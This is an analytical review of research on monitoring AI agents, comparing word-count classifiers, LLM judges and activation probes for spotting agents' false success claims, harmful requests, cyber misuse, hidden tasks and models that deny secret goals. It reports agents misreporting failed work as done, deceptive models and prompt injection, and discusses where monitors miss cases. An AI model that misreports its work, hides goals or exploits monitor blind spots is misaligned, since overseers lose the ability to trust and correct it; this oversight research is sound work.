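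The larger dataset has 9,876 transcripts of agents from eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The benchmark's grading program marked 8,146 as successes and 1,730 as failures. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. A failure counted as a false success if that message had a phrase such as "has been processed" and no admission such as "I cannot". This produced 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5 percent of them.

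The other 1,879 transcripts come from AppWorld, where agents write code to use apps for email, shopping and payments. These agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. Advani kept only tasks that the agents failed. The agents had recorded "success" on 1,425 of these and "fail" on 454.

The classifiers count words and pairs of words, then feed the counts into either logistic regression or a large set of decision trees. For AppWorld, the "words" are the names of the agent's calls to the apps. Advani also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, and tested all of these classifiers on tasks that were not in their training data.

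Advani used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini as judges, but only the first three on AppWorld. Advani asked each judge whether the agent had completed the task and how confident the judge was in that answer. The prompt varied. One version hid the agent's last message, one supplied a checklist and one asked the judge to go through the transcript turn by turn.

| Method | AUROC on τ²-bench | AUROC on AppWorld |
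|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.849 | 0.915 |
| Word counts with decision trees | 0.825 | 0.953 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.827 | 0.923 |
| Best judge and prompt | 0.640 | 0.537 |

The gap on τ²-bench is too large to be due to chance. The judges' test set had about 95 false successes and 105 real ones, so an AUROC of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.04. Choosing the best of 28 combinations of judge and prompt also inflates the judges' score.

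The case against judges depends on τ²-bench, because the AppWorld comparison is much less informative. All 200 AppWorld test transcripts were failures, so the right answer to the judges' question was always "no". The AUROC therefore measured whether the judges were more confident about one kind of failure than the other, not whether they recognised failed tasks. The agent's own status record defines the two kinds, so a company could separate them perfectly by reading it. A useful test would mix false successes with real ones, which have the same status record.

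### What misled the judges

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated the likelihood of completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for transcripts that ended with a claim of success than for those that ended with an admission of failure. On AppWorld, which has no closing message, Advani found that longer and more complex series of actions had a similar effect.

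Part of that gap is reasonable. An agent's admission that it failed is good evidence of failure, so a judge should be more certain about those cases. Confident language can't be the whole problem, because hiding the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's.

The strongest evidence against the judges comes from a prompt that included the benchmark's specification of the task, with a list of the expected actions. Comparing a transcript with such a list takes little judgment, yet Sonnet's AUROC was 0.632 and GPT-4o's was 0.529. Lack of information about the task therefore doesn't explain the judges' poor results.

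The wording of the question may also have hurt the judges' accuracy. τ-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse. If τ²-bench does too, a judge asked whether the agent "successfully" completed the user's task could reasonably answer no after a correct refusal, and the benchmark would count that answer as wrong. It would have been fairer to ask whether the agent handled the request correctly under the policy.

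### Labels, new domains and text patterns

The classifier was trained on thousands of labelled transcripts, while the judges were given none. The comparison still shows which method would work better for a company with plenty of labels, but it doesn't show that counting words recognises false success better than reading the transcript does.

Much of the classifier's lead disappeared in a new domain. When Advani trained logistic regression on airline transcripts and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its average AUROC was about 0.69, only 0.05 above the best judge. Adding 50 labelled examples per class from the new domain raised it to 0.79, and 100 raised it to 0.83. The same examples made the decision trees worse, lowering their AUROC from 0.66 to 0.54 with 100 per class. Only about 10 percent of the airline and retail transcripts were false successes, so someone would have to check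 roughly 1,000 transcripts to find 100. A company that can't check that many has less reason to prefer the classifier.

Changes in the agents also affect performance. A classifier trained on transcripts from 2024 had an AUROC of 0.73 on newer ones. Leaving out one family of models at a time reduced performance only slightly, and both kinds of word-count classifier still averaged 0.90 or above.

The text patterns may leak the label. By definition, every false success on τ²-bench contains a claim of completion and lacks the listed admissions of failure. Real successes didn't have to pass this filter. If a successful transcript ends with "I cannot", a classifier can therefore rule out a false success without learning anything about false claims.

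Advani checked for this by removing the 30 most informative words and word pairs, which lowered the AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. Training on everything except the last message still gave 0.924. The classifier therefore doesn't need the exact phrases. But these checks seem to use a random split, with the same tasks in the training and test data, so the classifier may have compensated by recognising tasks that agents often fail. Repeating the checks on unseen tasks would be more convincing. Using the text pattern itself as a baseline would also help, by showing how much of the 0.83 comes from the labelling rule.

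Judges trained on labels can exploit leaks too. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied judges that name the step where an agent went wrong. In one set of 311 transcripts, the benchmark's developers had planted the errors, and the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the planted step. Judges fine-tuned on these transcripts found the error at least 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.8 percent for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while the judges they tested without fine-tuning lost at most 9.

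### Correcting for the share of false successes

Advani also estimated how the two methods would work in practice, with people reviewing the most suspicious transcripts. If they review 10 percent, the paper's table lists a hit rate of 72 percent for the classifier and 13 percent for the best judge, so the judge appears to find far fewer false successes. The judge's precision, the share of flagged transcripts that really are false successes, is slightly higher, at 58 percent compared with 50 percent for the classifier.

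These figures can't come from the same mix of transcripts. In any set,

share of false successes = precision × share flagged / hit rate.

This gives 7 percent for the classifier (0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72) and 45 percent for the judge (0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13). The appendix doesn't state these two shares, but they match counts elsewhere in the paper. With the other failures removed, 616 of 8,762 transcripts were false successes, which is 7 percent. The judges' test set had about 95 false successes among 200, or 48 percent, and rounding explains the small difference from 45 percent.

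The share of false successes among the transcripts affects both recall and precision. If 48 percent of transcripts are false successes and people review only 10 percent of all transcripts, even a perfect judge can find at most 21 percent of the false successes. High precision is also easy to achieve, because flagging transcripts at random would be right 48 percent of the time.

To compare the methods fairly, one can keep the judge's hit rate h and false-alarm rate f and change only the share of false successes, π:

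precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

The judge flagged 20 of its 200 transcripts, about 12 of them false successes, so its hit rate was about 12 percent and its false-alarm rate about 8 percent. In 1,000 transcripts with 70 false successes, it would flag about 9 of the false successes and 74 of the other transcripts, 83 in total, for a precision of about 10 percent. Based on the paper's figures for a larger review, lowering the threshold to flag 100 would raise the hit rate to about 14 percent.

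The classifier's figures also need correcting, because the table probably describes tasks that the classifier was trained on. If its scores follow normal distributions, as in the earlier examples of added value, an AUROC of 0.94 implies a hit rate of 72 percent here, which is exactly the printed figure. An AUROC of 0.83 implies about 45 percent.

| Method, reviewing 100 of 1,000 transcripts | False successes found, out of 70 | False alarms |
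|---|---|---|
| Classifier, as printed | 50 | 50 |
| Classifier, estimate for unseen tasks | 31 | 69 |
| Best judge, with the same mix of transcripts | 10 | 90 |
| Random choice | 7 | 93 |

On unseen tasks, the classifier still finds about three times as many false successes as the judge, but its lead is smaller than it appears from the printed hit rates. The judge seemed more precise only because of the mix.

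The judge may still add something. A weighted average with 75 percent of the weight on the classifier and 25 percent on the judge raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855. This gain of about 0.02 is small, and with so few transcripts it could be partly luck.

A related correction estimates how common a problem really is from the share of cases that a judge flags:

true share = (share flagged − f) / (h − f).

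*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of the defects that judges miss in transaction agents, calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. It works badly for a weak judge because h and f are almost equal. Advani's best judge would flag 8.3 percent of the 1,000 transcripts above. With h = 12.2 percent and f = 8 percent, the formula correctly returns 7 percent. Measuring f as 7 percent instead would raise the estimate to 25 percent. The same one-point error in f with the classifier's reported rates would raise the estimate only from 7 to about 8 percent.

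Both error rates also have to be measured on the judge in use. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were successes marked as failures, while with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 errors were failures marked as successes. Changing the model can therefore reverse the direction of the bias even if the prompts stay the same.

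### Where judges beat simple methods

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge in Advani's test. Stronger models have since appeared, but no one seems to have repeated the test with them. Studies of related tasks have found mixed results, which depend heavily on the instructions and the kind of error.

A small judge can do worse than counting steps. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested an untrained judge with 24 billion parameters on 660 τ-bench transcripts. It labeled 99 percent of them failures. Even when the researchers ranked transcripts by the probability it gave to that verdict, its AUROC was 0.433, compared with 0.716 for the number of steps and 0.640 for transcript length. But length was an unreliable baseline, with an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks and 0.456 on retail tasks.

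A smaller judge did much better with clear instructions and a written procedure to check against. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk, with 300 faulty runs and 100 runs without a fault. Each faulty run was a copy of a correct run with one fault added, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply was identical to the one in the correct version.

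When a judge with 14 billion parameters saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When told to check every step, the same model caught all 200 hidden faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. Across all 300 faults, the model checking every step caught 86 percent, and a program with eight fixed rules caught 67 percent, also without false alarms.

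The judge clearly won this comparison, though the comparison covered a limited set of rules. The judge caught only 9 of 50 invented promises in the agent's replies. The faults were artificial, and 100 correct runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the 95 percent interval for that rate extends to 3.6 percent. If 5 percent of real runs had faults, precision could be anywhere from 55 to 100 percent within that interval.

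Advani's judges gained little or nothing from going through transcripts turn by turn. Mohammadi's judge had an easier task, because each fault broke a written rule and the evidence was in the steps. A judge that is good at checking a stated procedure may still be poor at working out what the final database should contain.

Artificial errors can also favour classifiers. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 on the AFTraj benchmark with a word-count classifier trained on 1,264 transcripts from other tasks. Both identified the right step in 82 of 163 failures.

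| Failures | Word-count classifier | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% | 63.9% |
| Natural errors (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| All (163) | 50.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% |

The tie between GPT-4.1 and the classifier depends on the benchmark's mix of planted and natural errors. With equal numbers of each, GPT-4.1 would lead by more than 8 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer judge, nearly matched the classifier on planted errors and was far ahead on natural ones, the kind a company would want to find. The kind of task may explain part of this difference, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural ones came from other tasks. Among 68 failures of a single type, the classifier's disadvantage on natural errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, with an interval that included zero. GPT-4.1 and the classifier were both right on only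 36 failures, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

The fairest comparison gives both methods the same labels. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues made this comparison in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), where the task was to grade how relevant search results are to a query. For each query, they showed 16 graded documents to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and trained a classifier on the same 16. The classifier was a small language model, which is a stronger baseline than word counts. Sonnet agreed with professional assessors more than the classifier did on five of seven collections. Four of these differences were clear, including 0.473 against 0.131 on a collection where few documents are relevant (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The classifier clearly did better on one collection, but they had tuned its settings on queries from that collection.

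Classifiers trained on more labels, 64 to 256 per query, did better than the best method that Agichtein and colleagues tested with 16. Together with Advani's results, this suggests that a judge is the better starting point when labels are scarce, and that a company should test a classifier again as it collects more labels.

In Agichtein and colleagues' own method, Claude Opus 5.5 writes three short programs for each query, which look mostly for particular words and phrases. The final grade is the average of the programs' grades, rounded down. Without any graded documents for the query, the programs agreed with the assessors about as well as Sonnet did on three collections. With 16 graded documents, they beat Sonnet on four collections, although the researchers had chosen documents that covered every grade, which requires knowing the grades in advance. An ordinary classifier that used similar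 word features, but one set of weights for all queries, did far worse. This fits Dawes's view that human experts were better at choosing what to look at than at combining the information, because the language model chooses the words and a program does the grading.

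## Comparing monitors that read a model's activations with those that read only text

A monitor that reads activations seems to have an obvious advantage, because it can look inside the model. But a language model computes its activations from text. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and all the text it has read can run the model and recompute every activation. The activations therefore contain nothing that the text and the weights don't already contain. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, writes this as

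I(Y; H | θ) = I(Y; T | θ).

Y is whatever the monitor should detect, T is the text so far, H is the full set of activations and θ is the weights. I(Y; T | θ) is how much information the text gives about Y to someone who knows the weights. The two sides are equal because the first layer represents each token separately, so one can also recover the text from the activations.

If the argument applies, activations can only help in practical ways. They may make the information easier to extract, so that a monitor needs fewer labelled examples or less computation. This advantage can be large. For example, the text of a program determines whether it has a bug, but a classifier that only counts words can't find it. A large network that reads the program may already have done most of the computation needed to find the bug, so that a linear probe only has to read the result from the activations.

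The argument assumes that the text monitor sees everything the model read. It fails if a company hides the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the model's written reasoning from the monitor. It also fails if the question is about the model itself and the monitor doesn't know the weights. Two models can deny having a secret goal in the same words even if only one is lying, and activations can reveal something about the weights that the words do not. A text classifier can learn some of this from labelled examples of one model's behaviour, and a developer can also find out by asking the model or rerunning it under different conditions.

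### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

Mishra and colleagues compared Latent Guard and other activation monitors with simpler methods for detecting harmful requests. Whether a request is harmful depends mostly on the request itself, and a text monitor can read all of it.

Latent Guard needs very little training. For each layer of the model, it averages the activations of 100 harmful requests that the model refused and of 100 harmless ones that it answered. It then scores a new request by

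score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)],

where h is the activations at the last token of the request and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Its developers wanted it to catch harmful requests even when the model complies with them.

Mishra and colleagues tested 38 activation monitors on each of 15 models, varying the method, the training data and the position of the token. On familiar kinds of request, the activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 and the word-count classifier had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, so this test barely separated them. The harder test had 1,712 harmful requests that were reworded, framed persuasively or disguised. It also had 536 harmless requests, some disguised in the same ways and others with alarming words added, such as "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination."

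The models themselves refused about 32 percent of the harmful requests and 4.5 percent of the harmless ones. The last column of the table shows how many harmful requests each method caught when it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. The figures are medians over the 15 models.

| Method | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, as published | 0.62 | 23% |
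| Word counts | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear classifier | 0.79 | 33% |
| Activations, linear probe | 0.81 | 31% |
| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 0.81 | 35% |
| Activations, small neural network | 0.81 | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 0.81 | 40% |
| The model's own refusals | not applicable | 32% |
| Latent Guard, moved to the last token before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |

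The comparison of word counts with the published Latent Guard is slightly unfair, because the word-count classifier had 4,000 training examples and Latent Guard had 200. But when given all 4,000 examples, Latent Guard reached only 0.65.

The linear probe beat word counts by a clear margin, but its lead over sentence embeddings was only 0.015 and was statistically clear in three of the 15 models. Activations didn't reduce the need for labels either. With 1,000 training examples, the best monitor reading activations at the end of the request scored 0.77, while the linear classifier on embeddings scored 0.80. Mishra and colleagues also cite Tillman and Mossing, who found in 2025 that probes beat a plain prompt only with enough labels.

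Persuasive arguments were the exception. On harmful requests justified with an argument, such as that they were for research into fraud prevention, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the classifier trained on embeddings, and the advantage was clear in all 15 models. Both classifiers had learned from the same 4,000 examples, so the activations must have made the harm easier to recognise despite the argument. This is the best evidence in the study that activations can be more useful than off-the-shelf text embeddings.

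The linear probe beat the models' refusals by a larger margin, but its false alarms make that result less useful. When the researchers set the threshold using only the harmless requests with alarming words, the probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the refusals did, while the neural network on embeddings caught only 3 points more. But at that threshold the probe also flagged 59 percent of the harmless requests in disguise, while the models refused 4 percent of them. The probe had learned to ignore alarming words, but its false alarms had shifted to another kind of harmless request.

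### Reading the model's decision instead of the harm

The highest figure in the table, 44 percent, came from having Latent Guard read the model's activations a few tokens later. Between the end of a request and the start of the reply, the model reads some formatting tokens that are the same for every request. By the last of these tokens, it must have information about how its reply will begin. A monitor that reads activations there might be detecting harm, or only that the model is about to refuse. If it detects only refusal, it would miss harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer.

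Mishra and colleagues separated these possibilities by looking at requests on which two models disagreed. Suppose model A refused some of these requests and answered the rest, and model B did the opposite. If the two models' monitors respond only to the wording, and in the same way, they rank the requests identically. A's monitor might then rank a request A refused above one A answered in 70 percent of pairs, but B's monitor would do the same for B in only 30 percent, because B refused the requests that A answered. The two figures total 100 percent. If each monitor follows its own model's decision, both figures can be high, and their sum exceeds 100 percent.

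Latent Guard's excess was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. On the same requests, the probability that the model's first word would begin a refusal had an excess of 0.45. In one example, a user wanted synonyms for "happy" so they could "murder" the word in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered and Gemma-3-12B refused. Latent Guard flagged the request only for Llama when read at the end of the request, but only for Gemma when read just before the reply, matching Gemma's mistake.

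Across all 38 monitors on the reworded requests, those with an excess of at least 0.25 beat the refusals by a median of 4 to 10 points, while those with an excess of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points. At the later position, the linear probe's gain over the refusals also fell as it was trained on more examples of harm, from 8 points with 200 examples to 3 with 1,000 and −2.5 with 4,000. More examples should have helped the probe if it had been succeeding by detecting harm.

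Much of the gain depends on how the researchers counted refusals. The monitor missed about 6 percent of the requests that the model had refused, which subtracted 2 points (0.32 × 0.06). It flagged 18 percent of the harmful requests that the model had supposedly answered, which added 12 points (0.68 × 0.18). But the researchers identified refusals by stock phrases, which was unreliable. When they checked 135 supposed answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

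The monitor may still have caught some real failures, since the 135 replies were a sample of all supposed answers, not just the ones it had flagged. Three or four of the 12 flagged replies that the researchers examined separately seemed to comply fully. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the 12-point difference (44 minus 32) is between two medians, while the median gain within a model was only 7.4 points.

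This kind of monitor could give early warning that a model is about to refuse, using little compute, but it is a poor independent check on the model. Llama Guard 3 caught nearly as many harmful requests without reading the activations. Even together, the two missed many harmful requests. In each of three models that the researchers examined more closely, between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasive requests got an answer and passed both Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard at either position.

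### High-stakes conversations

Activation monitors look much better when compared with a second large language model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets.

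The probes performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, whether prompted or fine-tuned for the task. They used about a millionth as much compute, because Llama had already produced the activations while answering. The probes were less accurate than prompted models with 27 or 70 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe found 43 percent of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model found 55 percent.

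McKenzie and colleagues tried to stop the probes from relying on vocabulary. GPT-4o's first attempts at training data leaned heavily on particular words, so the researchers used a word-count classifier to find and remove examples whose labels could be guessed from words such as "trivial". Similar clues may remain in some of the test data. On one set of medical dialogues, probes that used only the highest-scoring token did nearly as well as those that used the whole conversation, and the researchers suggest that the stakes there may depend on specific words. A word-count classifier also needs very little compute, so saving compute is a reason to choose probes over large language models but not over simple text classifiers.

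The strongest result for the probes came from combining them with language models. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations on which the probe was least certain to a language model and averaged the two scores. This beat either method alone for the same amount of computation. It worked even with a small language model that was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. As few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting also improved the probes, and with more examples the probes beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

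### Probes for Gemini and other cybersecurity monitors

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared several probe designs against Gemini models prompted to do the same job. Their main measure was an error rate that weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

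| Monitor | Weighted error | Attacks missed in very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 13.4% |
| DeepMind's selected probe | 2.64% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 55.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 99.1% |

The simple linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. If a harmful passage of ten tokens scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only about 0.00001 in a prompt of 900,000. The selected probe calculates a weighted average in each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so extra harmless text doesn't dilute the score. But keeping only the highest average creates more chances for a false alarm. A related design that kept the highest-scoring tokens missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82 percent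 of the harmless ones.

On average, the selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When Flash judged the 8 percent of cases on which the probe was least certain, the combined error rate was lower than either had alone, though the error bars were wide. The two differed more in some cases, such as when another model had rewritten attacks as part of a story. The selected probe missed 42 percent of these attacks and Flash missed 21 percent.

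These results support the claim about cost much more strongly than any claim that activations provide extra information. The probes were trained on labelled cyberattack requests, while the Gemini monitors were only prompted. Comparing the probes with a text classifier trained on the same requests would show how much of their performance came from the activations and how much from the labels.

The same uncertainty affects a newer comparison by the company Reflection AI, which tested a monitor for its own model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) split long records of AI agents at work into short passages and labelled each as harmful or harmless. Their activation probe caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages. Kimi K3, a large language model that read each passage with the text before it, caught 72.7 percent. The researchers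 set both thresholds so that at most 5 percent of harmless records in a separate validation set would trigger an alarm.

The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages of the same general kind as the test data. Its lead disappeared on other tests. On single cybersecurity requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models ranked cases better than the probe at false-alarm rates below 10 percent. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56 percent and the language models between 0 and 0.09 percent, although the language models judged whole sessions and the probe judged every token. The probe is probably better for finding the harmful part of a long record, and a language model may be better at avoiding false alarms about ordinary users.

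### Whether the original activations matter

None of these comparisons shows whether a monitor needs the activations from when the model acted. Running the model again on the same text could be enough. Oldfield and colleagues tested this with monitors that predict whether a planted suggestion changed a model's answer. Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that was added to the model after the conversation ended and answered a question about what had just happened.

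They trained one monitor on the original conversations and one on each of three altered versions. The first version had the same words pasted into a single message. The second kept the words and layout but added a system prompt, which changed all the later activations. The third was a paraphrase. All four monitors had to predict what the model had done in the original conversation.

Across four models, the monitors with the original activations had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The range was 0.95 to 0.97 with the same words in a different format or with the added system prompt, and 0.87 to 0.91 with a paraphrase. The AUROC was highest with the original activations in every setting, but by at most 0.014 over the best alternative.

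This is roughly what the information argument predicts. The words and the weights are enough to reconstruct almost everything useful, and changing the words loses more information than changing the activations does. The small remaining advantage suggests that the information is a little easier to extract from the original run. The advantage also appeared in a test on one model where the monitor had to predict the effect of a suggestion before the model had seen it.

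The experiment does not show that text alone is sufficient, because every monitor used the activations of the same model. Oldfield and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Karvonen and colleagues in which methods with access to activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than methods without it.

### Tools that turn activations into text

Several new tools describe activations in words. Like sparse autoencoders, they are meant to make activations understandable to people. One such tool, the natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models. One writes a short English explanation of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation. Developers train both models to make the reconstruction accurate and often judge the tool by the reconstruction's accuracy.

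Denamganaï proves that this measure cannot show whether a person would learn the truth from the explanations. Suppose the first model always swapped the words "copyright" and "trademark" in its explanations, and the second model swapped them back. The reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but anyone reading the explanation would be misled, so a useful test has to measure what a reader learns.

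In Denamganaï's test, a language model wrote a short true statement about each of roughly 95 real conversations, then up to eight false versions that changed one or two details. A judge read the explanation of a single activation from near the end of the conversation and tried to pick out the true statement. As a control, the judge repeated the task with an explanation from a different conversation, so any success had to come from the statements themselves, for example because the false ones sounded slightly odd. The gain is how far the right explanation raises the score from the control level towards a perfect 1, the same correction as for an agent that does nothing.

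For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12 percent. For Gemma-3-12B, the gain was 26 percent. When the judge read the conversation instead, it scored 0.999 and the gain was 99.7 percent. Even a small model that only checks whether one text implies another gained 63 percent from the conversation. The explanations conveyed the general subject. With Qwen's explanations, the judge scored 0.857 at telling which conversation a statement described, but most of the details were missing or wrong.

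An automatic reader that compared the explanations with reworded true statements scored 0.721, the highest of any method that did not read the conversation. But its control score was 0.699, so almost all of its success came from how the statements were written.

Two other tools did no better. The logit lens, which lists the words that an activation would make most likely if it came from the last layer, gave the judge a gain of at most 7 percent. An Activation Oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, gave a gain of 19 percent. That may understate what the oracle can do, because Denamganaï asked it only to describe the text and used activations from a layer it was not trained on.

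Reading the conversation was bound to work best in this test, since every statement was about what the conversation said. Denamganaï therefore also tried a question that can't be answered from the text. A model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. If the model answers D, the hint may have changed its answer, or it may have been going to answer D anyway. The text looks the same in both cases, so Denamganaï ran the model again without the hint to see whether the answer changed.

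The hints that changed an answer nearly always pointed to a wrong option, while the others usually pointed to the right one. A simple rule, which predicted that the hint had changed the answer whenever it pointed to a wrong option, therefore achieved a gain of 57 percent without using any information about the model. On questions where this rule could not help, no judge reading the explanations gained more than 8 percent. Yet a linear probe trained for the purpose could detect from the activations whether the hint had changed the answer, so the tools meant to put this information into words left most of it out.

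### The mixed record on deception

The theoretical case for reading activations is strongest for lie detection, because a false statement is a lie only if the model has reason to know better, and the text may not show whether it does. Direct comparisons have had mixed results. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chan and colleagues in which probes predicted the safety of a model's answers at least as well as text monitors did, and work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which access to a model's internals did not help an AI agent that audits other models.

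Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on about 153,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model had said something it had reason to know was false. They then tested the probes on AI agents given a hidden task alongside their ordinary one. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. On another, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The differences were larger at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. For the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor using Kimi K3.

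The text monitors did not see the agents' reasoning or system prompts, so the condition behind the information argument probably did not hold, and part of the probes' lead may have come from text that the monitors could not read. Some leading commercial models also did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The comparison is good evidence that a low-compute probe can compete with a text monitor that sees only an agent's actions, but weaker evidence that it can compete with one that has full access.

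The researchers also tested eight models trained to have a secret goal and deny it. Some of the denials were lies, and others were honest answers about goals that the model did not have, so a monitor reading only the text could not tell them apart. The probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective on seven of the same models. The weakest result was 0.63, for a model that may never have acquired the belief its training was meant to give it. If so, its denials were not lies, and the low score would be weak evidence about how well the probe detects lies.

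But a much simpler method did just as well on these models. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the main probe. The probes were better than this baseline at detecting hidden tasks, so they can add something. But succeeding where text alone fails does not show that a monitor needs the activations, because asking the model one more question is sometimes enough.

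## Setting an alarm threshold and counting the cost

A monitor with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm, because the company that deploys it has to pick one threshold, usually by setting a limit on false alarms. Suppose 6 percent of harmless cases score higher than every bad case, and the other 94 percent score lower than every bad case. The AUROC is 0.94. But any threshold low enough to catch a bad case also flags at least 6 percent of the harmless ones, so if the limit is 5 percent, the monitor catches no bad cases.

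A monitor with a lower AUROC can be the better alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained a monitor to do well only at false-alarm rates of up to 10 percent, which lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. With the threshold set for a 10 percent limit, its hit rate rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7 to 6.7 percent. However, Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt for a 5 percent limit lowered the hit rate.

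### Three monitors in four settings

Gao's main experiment used four settings to compare a text-only monitor, a monitor that reads activations, and a combination of the two. The first setting uses medical texts from McKenzie and colleagues' data on high-stakes conversations. In the second, the monitor predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. In the third, the AgentDojo benchmark, an attacker plants instructions in a tool's output, and the monitor predicts whether an AI agent that reads the output will follow them. In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether an agent will fail a task in a web application.

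Gao set each threshold on separate calibration data, for false-alarm limits of 5 and 10 percent, and then applied it unchanged to the test cases. The last two columns give the hit rate and the actual false-alarm rate.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes texts | Text only | 0.94 | 38%, 0.3% | 67%, 5.0% |
| High-stakes texts | Activations | 0.94 | 50%, 1.0% | 65%, 2.0% |
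| High-stakes texts | Combined | 0.96 | 64%, 0.7% | 74%, 2.3% |
| Refusals | Text only | 0.90 | 61%, 4.7% | 74%, 11.8% |
| Refusals | Activations | 0.93 | 72%, 1.8% | 78%, 8.7% |
| Refusals | Combined | 0.93 | 72%, 2.4% | 78%, 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Text only | 0.79 | 5%, 2.7% | 58%, 20.0% |
| AgentDojo | Activations, last token | 0.80 | 5%, 0% | 53%, 18.7% |
| AgentDojo | Combined | 0.80 | 3%, 0% | 58%, 20.0% |
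| AgentDojo | Activations, average over tokens | 0.92 (per attempt) | 0%, 0% | 11%, 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | All three | 0.85 to 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

On the high-stakes texts, the combined monitor caught 64 percent of the high-stakes cases at the stricter setting, while the text-only monitor caught 38 percent, even though the combined monitor's lead in AUROC looks negligible. The gain is 26 percentage points, with a paired bootstrap interval of 15 to 43. The text-only monitor used only word features, and a stronger one might close the gap because activations contain no information beyond what is in the text and the model's weights.

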